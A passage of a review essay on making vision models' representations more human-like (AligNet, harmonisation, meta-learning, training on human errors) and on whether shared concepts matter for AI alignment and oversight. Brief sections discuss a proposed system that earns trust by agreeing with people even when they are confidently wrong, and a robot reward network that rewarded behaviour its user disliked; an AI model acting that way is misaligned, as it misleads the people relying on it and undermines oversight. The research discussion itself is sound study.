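| DINOv1 (self-supervised) | 52 / 56 / 66 | 63 / 60 / 63 |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 57 / 49 / 69 | 58 / 55 / 62 |
| SigLIP (images with text) | 47 / 52 / 68 | 53 / 57 / 61 |

An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time on sets from different categories and 66 per cent of the time on sets from the same category. The student models could beat the first figure because they had learned to predict the typical answer, which individuals often don't give. AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more human-like. On sets from different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from 0.18 or less to about 0.5.

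Across all seven students, fitting the teacher to human judgements added 8 to 19 percentage points over the control on sets from different categories, but only 0 to 7 on sets from a single category. This is unsurprising because THINGS has only one photograph for each kind of object, so it contains no comparisons within a kind. Telling faces apart also requires fine distinctions, so a model that agrees with people about broad categories may still recognise faces by quite different features.

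AligNet training also improved one-shot learning, in which a model sees one labelled example of each category, in 32 of 40 tests. DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. All the students improved when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as other breeds of dog. On unaltered photographs that most networks misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

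On the one-shot task, the control students, taught by the ordinary teacher, improved almost as much as those taught by the human-like teacher, so most of the gain came from learning from a strong model. The human judgements added a small but consistent improvement. They may have mattered more when the subgroups changed, because SigLIP-So400m improved after training on its own adjusted judgements, with no stronger model to learn from.

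Some models got slightly worse at some tasks. SigLIP lost accuracy on damaged photographs and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained almost no accuracy or lost some on several variants of ImageNet. DINOv1 became worse at judging which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. Weaker models generally gained the most, so the benefits may not carry over to the strongest current models.

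### Training on the regions people choose

Harmonisation trains a model on which parts of an image people consider important, whereas AligNet trains it on which images people find alike. Fel and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet both to name the object and to produce a gradient map that resembled the ClickMe map of the same photograph. They compared the maps at several levels of blur and counted only the most important regions, so a network didn't have to match every detail of the ClickMe map.

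Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's match with the human maps from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the human ceiling and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet50 made similar gains, while EfficientNetB0 became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. Fel and colleagues had also trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without the human maps, and both matched their published accuracy, so the settings alone don't explain those two networks' gains. A network can evidently become both more accurate and more human-like, even though more accurate networks had tended to match people less well.

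The match with human maps is weak evidence of shared features, because the training rewarded that match. A network might learn to produce human-looking gradients while still partly relying on the background. The test with partly revealed pictures is more convincing because the training didn't include it. As more of the important pixels became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's.

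Harmonised networks also predicted brain activity better than ordinary ones. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from two monkeys, each shown 14 photographs in many positions to reveal which parts of each picture drove their neurons. Six harmonised networks predicted the responses significantly better than the best of 135 others. In highly accurate ordinary networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds, while the monkeys' neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces. The electrodes were in areas known for responding to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always painted animals' faces, so harmonisation may help less with neurons elsewhere.

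Linsley and Serre take the harmonisation results as evidence that the mismatch comes from the networks' training images and goals, not their design. The experiments show that existing designs can become much more human-like, but design may still matter, since even the harmonised transformer remained well below the human ceiling.

None of these experiments tested resistance to adversarial attacks. The evidence on attacks comes from a different method, training networks to match brain recordings. *Monkey upload* reports that earlier networks trained to match the primary visual cortex of primates mostly became more resistant to both attacks and common kinds of image damage.

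### More human-like without human judgements

Collecting millions of judgements is expensive, and children don't learn to see by studying other people's answers. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) suspected that broad categories might be enough. They took a trained network's representations of ImageNet photographs and found the direction along which the photographs varied most. They split the photographs into two classes at the midpoint of that direction. Splitting along a second direction made four classes, and a third made eight. They then trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into these classes.

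Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched brain recordings from people and monkeys at least as well as networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They also matched human similarity judgements on THINGS better than every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The content of the classes mattered. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs into classes by patterns in the raw pixels, the resulting networks matched the brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. Classes based on hand-made distinctions or on broad categories from an English dictionary gave results similar to the main ones.

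The comparisons used RSA, and the largest differences between images can dominate its results. A network trained on eight broad classes learns to separate them widely, and people's judgements of 1,854 very different objects also depend heavily on broad categories. The network never has to distinguish two breeds of dog during training, and this test would hardly detect whether it could. When Mehta and Bonner instead used linear prediction, which can amplify weaker patterns, coarse training still did as well as training on 1,000 categories.

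In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, that human vision has to support tasks nobody can list in advance. Meta-learning trains a model to pick up new tasks quickly. In each task, the model received a series of images and predicted whether each one fitted a hidden rule, such as "small animals" or "fabric items". It received the correct answer after each prediction, so it could gradually infer the rule.

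One of four frozen networks encoded the images for the model, and a linear transformation learned during training reshaped these representations. Demircan and colleagues then tested the reshaped representations on their own. They predicted people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS better than the original representations did for all four networks, and on Levels they did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. They also better predicted how people learned hidden categories, but predictions of how people learned which images earned rewards improved for only two of the four networks.

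A control model was trained on the same tasks but never had to work out the rule, and it matched people less well in most comparisons. So the need to learn quickly seems to matter, not just the variety of tasks. Tasks based on textures and object parts also worked less well than tasks based on whole concepts.

Neither method trained models on people's similarity judgements, but both drew on human knowledge indirectly. The rules for meta-learning came from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, which had learned from captions. Some of Mehta and Bonner's classes also came from CLIP, and others came from a network trained on labelled photographs. The experiments therefore support the idea that broad distinctions and flexible learning make representations more human-like, but they don't show that a network could learn the right distinctions without human knowledge.

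### When similarity depends on context

The methods so far give each image a fixed representation, but people's judgements depend on what they are comparing. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, leaving two vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people picked the canoe, leaving two pictures containing animals.

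Their method uses the context image to change how much each part of a representation counts. In a simplified version, each picture has one score for animals and one for vehicles: (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (1, 1) for the cart. Multiplying the matching scores and adding the results gives the cart a similarity of 1 to both the dog and the canoe. If the deer image doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the cart's similarity becomes 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out.

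Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15 per cent and helped all three models tested, including the versions already trained with AligNet. But the odd-one-out trials were converted from a different task, in which participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues treated the central picture as the context and a picture that people hadn't chosen as the odd one out. A model that ignored the central picture therefore lacked the picture people had used for comparison. The method clearly uses context, but this experiment can't measure how much context affects similarity judgements in general.

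### Learning people's mistakes

A model can also learn from the answers people give, including the wrong ones. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained four small vision-language models on human responses from the model-vs-human benchmark. If seven of ten people called a blurred bear a bear and three called it a dog, the target was 0.7 for "bear" and 0.3 for "dog". For comparison, Hou trained the same models on the correct labels alone.

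The main score was −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to a person's answer, so lower scores are better. A model that gave "dog" a probability of 0.3 would score 1.20 for a person who answered "dog". Hou left one kind of image (blurred photographs, noisy photographs or sketches) out of each training run. Each of the four models had three runs for each kind left out, which made 36 comparisons.

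| Test | Training on people's answers predicted better | No clear difference | Training on correct labels predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of image left out of training | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| A separate experiment with 145 people | 0 | 7 | 29 |

In the first test, two of the four models trained on people's answers did worse when Hou gave each image the answers to another image of the same category, so these two had learned something about individual images. In the separate experiment, the same two models did better when they had learned the average answers for each category than when they had learned the answers to individual images. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the images, participants and procedure all differed from the original benchmark.

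One benefit of training on people's answers carried over to the separate experiment. When a person made a mistake, these models made the same mistake 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models trained on correct labels. A model can therefore get better at predicting people's specific errors while getting worse at predicting their answers overall. Training on people's answers also tended to make the models less accurate on the benchmark, and a model that shares people's mistakes is less useful for checking their work.

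### Human features or human answers?

A model trained on people's judgements can match those judgements without relying on the features people use. It might group sharks with dolphins, as a person would, but do so because both usually appear against blue water, just as the earlier network sorted cows and camels by the ground.

Some of these methods can't teach a model to extract new features. AligNet's teacher and the meta-learned representations both come from linear formulas applied to frozen networks. These formulas can only strengthen, weaken or recombine what a network has already extracted. The information that raised the teacher's agreement with people must therefore have been in its representations already, but with too little weight or obscured by other information. AligNet's students could change more deeply because training adjusted the whole network.

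The AligNet researchers came closest to testing the difference by comparing two versions of one student model, one trained by the human-like teacher and the other by the control. They picked the 200 same-category image pairs for which the two versions' similarity scores differed most, and 49 people rated how similar the images in each pair were. These ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the version trained by the human-like teacher and at −0.12 with the control version's. The control version seemed to separate images by colour or style, for instance by treating a black-and-white photograph of a red panda as very different from a colour one.

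This is good evidence that the human judgements changed what the student treats as important. But the researchers had told participants to ignore superficial visual features and judge the content, so the ratings don't show which visual properties people or the student use to recognise a red panda.

A better test would edit photographs that weren't used in training, changing the animal's outline, its fur or the background one at a time, and measure how much each edit changed the answers of people, the original model, the AligNet student and the control student. If training had made the AligNet student's features more human, its sensitivity to each edit should move towards people's, and by more than the control student's. If it had only learned to reproduce human judgements, it would still agree with people on ordinary photographs but disagree more on edited ones, such as a shark on a lawn.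 A similar test for faces could use Abudarham and Yovel's edits. A model that training had made more human-like should respond more to a change in lip thickness than to an equally large change in the distance between the eyes.

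## Why shared features might matter for AI alignment, and the case against

A vision model might not do what people want even if it passed those tests and responded to edited animals and faces just as people do. But Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values, so the match would remove one obstacle to shared values.

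One of their examples is a child and an adult dividing juice. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult might both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume.

A concept is broader than a feature. A person's concept of a wolf includes their beliefs about what wolves are, as well as visible features such as a pointed muzzle. Another example in the essay is a network that learned to label photographs "wolf" because of the snow in the background, so its label did not stand for the same concept that people use the word for.

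### Wrong concepts, wrong goals

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put the argument in mathematical form. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does and infers the goals that would best explain it:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The standard version assumes that the person sees their options as they really are. The 2023 paper drops that assumption and has the system infer the person's simplified picture of the situation, called a construal, at the same time:

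P(goal, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, construal) × P(goal, construal)

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, though she may not know it is unlocked. Suppose that on the first of three trips, she can reach the bakery by the street and goes there. On the other two, she would have to cut through the building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite nine times out of ten when she thinks she can reach both places, and that if she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there.

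| Alice's preference | Does she know the building is unlocked? | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building considers only the first two rows and concludes with 90 per cent confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely concludes with 83 per cent confidence that she prefers the bakery.

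The same thing happened in the paper's simulations, which used small mazes instead of a city. When a simulated person didn't know about the shortcuts and reached their preferred goal in only one maze out of three, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. The method that also inferred the construal identified the correct preference.

The paper also gives a formula for the most reward a system could lose by ignoring the construal:

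γ × *R* ÷ (1 − γ)² × *d*

Here *R* is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and *d* is the largest mismatch between an action's real effects and the effects the person expects. The limit this formula gives can be too loose to be informative. Suppose *R* = 1, γ = 0.9, and Alice wrongly thinks a door is locked. Then *d* is 2, its maximum, and the limit is 180. But total reward must lie between −10 and 10, so two plans can differ by at most 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

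The experimenters then showed 100 participants the routes of four simulated people, and asked whether each person knew about the shortcuts and which goal they preferred. In three of the cases, between 98 and 99 per cent of participants inferred the right preference. In the hard case, where the person preferred a goal they often thought they couldn't reach, 70 per cent did. Across the four cases, participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those from the method that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those from the standard method.

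Four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions also told participants that people might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can take someone's ignorance into account, but not that they do so unprompted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) provides some evidence that they do. Its participants explained a simulated person's behaviour in their own words, and false beliefs were among their leading explanations.

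Behaviour alone may never be enough to separate what people want from how they think. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that many combinations of goals and ways of planning fit any behaviour equally well, however many situations the system observes. If Alice eats fast food, she might love it, or she might hate it and always choose what she likes least. Preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the true one either. The system needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn from watching them. In the maze experiment, the researchers supplied these assumptions by allowing only two construals, but they acknowledge that a real street offers countless possibilities.

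### Learning values from similarities

If sharing people's concepts helps a system learn their values, then a system that judges similarity as people do should learn those values faster and do less harm while learning. If someone scolds such a robot for stealing sweets, it should also become warier of other actions people consider similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper".

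1. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on morality, honesty or one of eight other scales.
2. The researchers obtained a similarity table for the same actions from each of 20 language models, and correlated it with the human one.
3. They gave each table to a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. It used the table to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. Any action rated below 50 counted as bad.
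4. The program had learned from only 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25, with no further learning.

The table shows how a language model's agreement with people correlates with the program's results on five of the ten scales. If human-like representations help, agreement should correlate positively with reward and negatively with bad choices.

| Scale | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
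|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

A more human-like similarity table clearly helped the program judge new actions on every scale except difficulty, which people may rate according to their own abilities. The evidence on safety during learning is mixed. On four scales, including morality, programs with more human-like tables made more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions rated just below 50, and that the same programs chose far fewer of the worst actions. This explanation is reasonable, but it changes the measure of harm after the results were known.

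The claim about speed rests on a separate simulation, in which the researchers computed the similarity table from made-up morality scores and then corrupted it by varying amounts. Programs with less corrupted tables learned faster, which is unsurprising because the tables already contained information about the scores the programs had to learn. People may also think about right and wrong when they judge whether two actions are similar, so even the human table may contain part of what the program had to learn.

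A control experiment suggests that the benefit is specific to human values. The program made 594 bad choices in 1,000 rounds of learning morality when the similarities reflected only the length of each description, compared with 38 when it used the human similarities. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the program did better during learning with the length-based similarities.

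None of this involved images. No model's similarities correlated with people's above 0.40, so even the closest match was weak. When nine chatbots chose the actions themselves, most averaged less than one bad choice, and the correlations shrank to 0.10 for reward and −0.16 for bad choices. Developers had already trained those models extensively on human preferences, so human-like similarities had little to add. The paper calls representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

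### A robot that learns what to look at

The closest test with a vision model comes from robotics. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot arm pushing objects to a target area for someone who wanted the objects pushed together rather than one at a time. A program standing in for the person ranked 150 sets of three videos. The researchers used these rankings to adjust the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network so that videos the person would like had similar representations. The robot then earned rewards when the video of its own actions resembled good demonstrations.

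It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a robot rewarded according to the person's true preferences. Robots that used other vision networks succeeded about 10 per cent of the time at most, as did a robot whose network learned to predict rewards directly from the same 150 rankings. That network gave high rewards to behaviour the person disliked, and seemed to rely on irrelevant parts of the scene.

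This is good evidence that a robot can pursue the wrong goal because its vision network represents the wrong things. It is weaker evidence for putting concepts before values, because the rankings expressed the person's values, and the network learned what mattered from them. The researchers made the network sensitive to one preference, not more human-like in general. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with real robots, which started from 20 rankings by real people. One robot learned to lift a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing the middle. The method needed a fifth as much human preference data as usual.

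### Features that overseers cannot see

Shared features might also help people check a system's work. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that people collaborate by simulating what others are thinking and what they will do next. That works less well with a system that relies on features people can't perceive.

*Reading Race* (2021) showed that ordinary networks can learn to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even when the researchers cropped the images or added noise. Clinical experts can't do this, so if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists would have no way to tell from the same images.

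A strong objection to the view that shared features matter for alignment is that overseers don't have to recognise a feature to catch the harm it does. A hospital that records patients' race can compare a model's error rates between groups without knowing which image features the model uses. But someone has to suspect that race matters, have the records and wait for enough errors to accumulate. Overseers can't make this comparison for a feature that nobody has thought of, because the hospital won't have recorded it.

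Features that people can't see may also be worth having. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players with a move that he said no human would have made. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts missing from human play from a chess program that had learned by playing against itself, then taught them to four grandmasters. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, all four improved. Restricting the program to concepts that grandmasters already used would have excluded these. Rane and colleagues accept in their 2024 essay that such surprises are desirable when the aim is discovery, but not in a self-driving car.

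### Following an instruction in new cases

Instructions also depend on shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "a moment in a rabbit's life", and everything the linguist sees would fit all three. A system that learns the word "pedestrian" from examples has the same problem. The 2024 essay cites a self-driving Uber that killed someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and attributes the death to the car's failure to understand that people cross there. An instruction to stop for pedestrians would not have helped if the car's concept of a pedestrian excluded this person.

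To follow an instruction, a model needs to apply its words to the same things people do, but it can use different features to do so. A car that detected people by their body heat might find pedestrians at night better than a driver does. People don't have identical concepts either. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a red one, another thinks of a green one, and they sort out any confusion by talking.

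Shared features aren't strictly necessary, but developers can only check whether a car identifies pedestrians correctly in the situations they test. In other situations, its accuracy depends on which features it uses. A car that relied on body heat would fail on a hot day in ways a driver might not anticipate, whereas a driver would anticipate how a car that relied on shape would fail in fog. Relying on the same features as people makes a car's behavior in untested cases easier to predict, though not necessarily safer.

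### Copying people's prejudices

Human perception is a questionable standard for vision models. People recognize faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races (the other-race effect), and they readily judge from a photograph whether a stranger is trustworthy, even though a face can't show that.

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found human-like biases in how 43 versions of CLIP judge faces. The more widely people shared a bias, the more strongly the models reflected it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which summarises that work, reports that models trained on more data picked up subtler biases and associated traits with one another more as people do. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP, inherited the biases. *Social Perception of Faces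 in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) also found that CLIP makes social judgements about faces, even though its training images cover all sorts of subjects.

These results are awkward for anyone who measures progress by agreement with people. A model that judged strangers' trustworthiness just as people do would score at the noise ceiling, but most people would not want it screening job applicants. Developers could aim for human-like features when a system identifies people and avoid human-like impressions of character. That is sensible, but it requires deciding which human judgements are worth copying, which developers can't do from similarity data.

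### Partners who make different mistakes

A system that sees exactly as people do will also miss what they miss, so combining its judgements with theirs brings no benefit. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes this as a tradeoff. In the paper's mathematical model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When unsure, they take an AI system's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident.

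Suppose someone is right in 60 per cent of the cases they feel unsure about, and in those cases they follow a system's advice as often as it agrees with their confident judgements. One system agrees with those judgements 90 per cent of the time and is right in 80 per cent of the unsure cases. With its advice, the person gets 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent of the unsure cases right. A second system is right in 90 per cent of the unsure cases but agrees with the confident judgements only half the time. With this system, the person gets only 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent right, because they ignore its advice more often.

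Amin and colleagues therefore propose two systems, one that agrees with people when they are likely to be confident and another that corrects them when they aren't. On an image task built from data on people's accuracy and confidence, the two systems raised the human-AI team's accuracy by up to 9 per cent compared with an ordinary system. The obvious flaw for AI safety is that the first system earns trust by agreeing with people even when they are confidently wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that they are right.

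When people and AI models make different errors, combining their judgements can improve accuracy, but most of this benefit has yet to be achieved in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. An AI model got 65.3 per cent right and groups of three people got 62.5 per cent. Choosing the correct judgement every time the two differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent, but the best rule tested for choosing between them averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two. When people saw the model's suggested answers, their accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent.

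### The same concepts and opposite goals

Even if a model's concepts matched ours perfectly, its goals could still differ. In the maze experiment, two of the simulated people understood the shortcuts equally well but wanted opposite things.

Training a system to do what people want can even make it less like them. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer a question politely and 40 per cent curtly, and a language model's answers split the same way. If developers reward politeness until 95 per cent of its answers are polite, users will like the model more even though it resembles people less. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes this point more generally: once a model matches human behaviour, training it on any preference between answers moves it away from that behaviour. This concerns answers rather than features, but it means that resemblance to people can't be used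 to measure whether an AI system serves them.

Defenders of the concepts-first argument can accept this objection, since they claim only that shared concepts are a prerequisite for alignment. The objection does count against the stronger hope that giving a system more human-like concepts will also make its goals more human-like.

### Translating instead of matching

Alice's case suggests an alternative to matching. The observer that worked out her preference knew that she believed the building was locked and that she was wrong, so it could have told her about the shortcut. An observer that shared her mistaken belief would also have understood her preference, but could not have helped her.

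Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines lack. A new word would also remind researchers that a unit that seems to respond to "sentiment" may not respond to what people mean by it. In a first demonstration, they taught a language model new words for the length and variety of its answers by adding entries to its vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

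They don't expect the two sets of concepts to converge by themselves, because systems that surpass people will probably develop more concepts that people don't have. The chess evidence fits both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from the program, although it had never seen a human game. The later experiment found concepts that were new to grandmasters.

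Teaching people a model's features keeps useful ones that would be lost by making the model match human vision, so it is the better aim where people can learn them. It is unknown whether they usually can. The chess researchers selected concepts that they could teach to another program, and the people they taught were among the world's best players. Chess positions are also easy to describe, while a faint pattern spread over an X-ray may have no description that would help a radiologist see it.

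### From vision models to other AI systems

An image classifier has no goals, and Wynn and colleagues remark that it is unclear what values, apart from fairness, anyone would want one to learn. The argument about shared values therefore applies to vision models mainly when they guide something that acts, such as a robot or a car. The evidence for those cases is direct but narrow. It consists of a simulated robot arm that pursued the wrong goal until researchers adjusted its vision network, and a few real-world tasks such as picking up a bag of crisps. The arguments about hidden features and copied prejudices apply even to classifiers used on their own, because people already act on their answers.

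The argument that shared features matter for alignment is mostly extrapolation when applied to AI systems in general. Harm, consent and honesty aren't visible properties like fur or eyebrows, so a model could match people on every photograph used in this research and still represent those concepts differently. The only experiment on learning such values used 50 sentences, and tests of the formal argument used mazes with two possible construals.

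Researchers could use existing models to help test whether human-like vision makes it easier for a system to learn what people want. AligNet produced pairs of vision models that differ in whether their teacher model had learned from human judgements. Each model in a pair could provide the vision for a robot that learns a household's preferences from feedback, with both robots given the same tasks and the same amount of feedback. If human-like vision helps, the robot whose vision model had the human-trained teacher should need fewer corrections and break fewer things while it learns.
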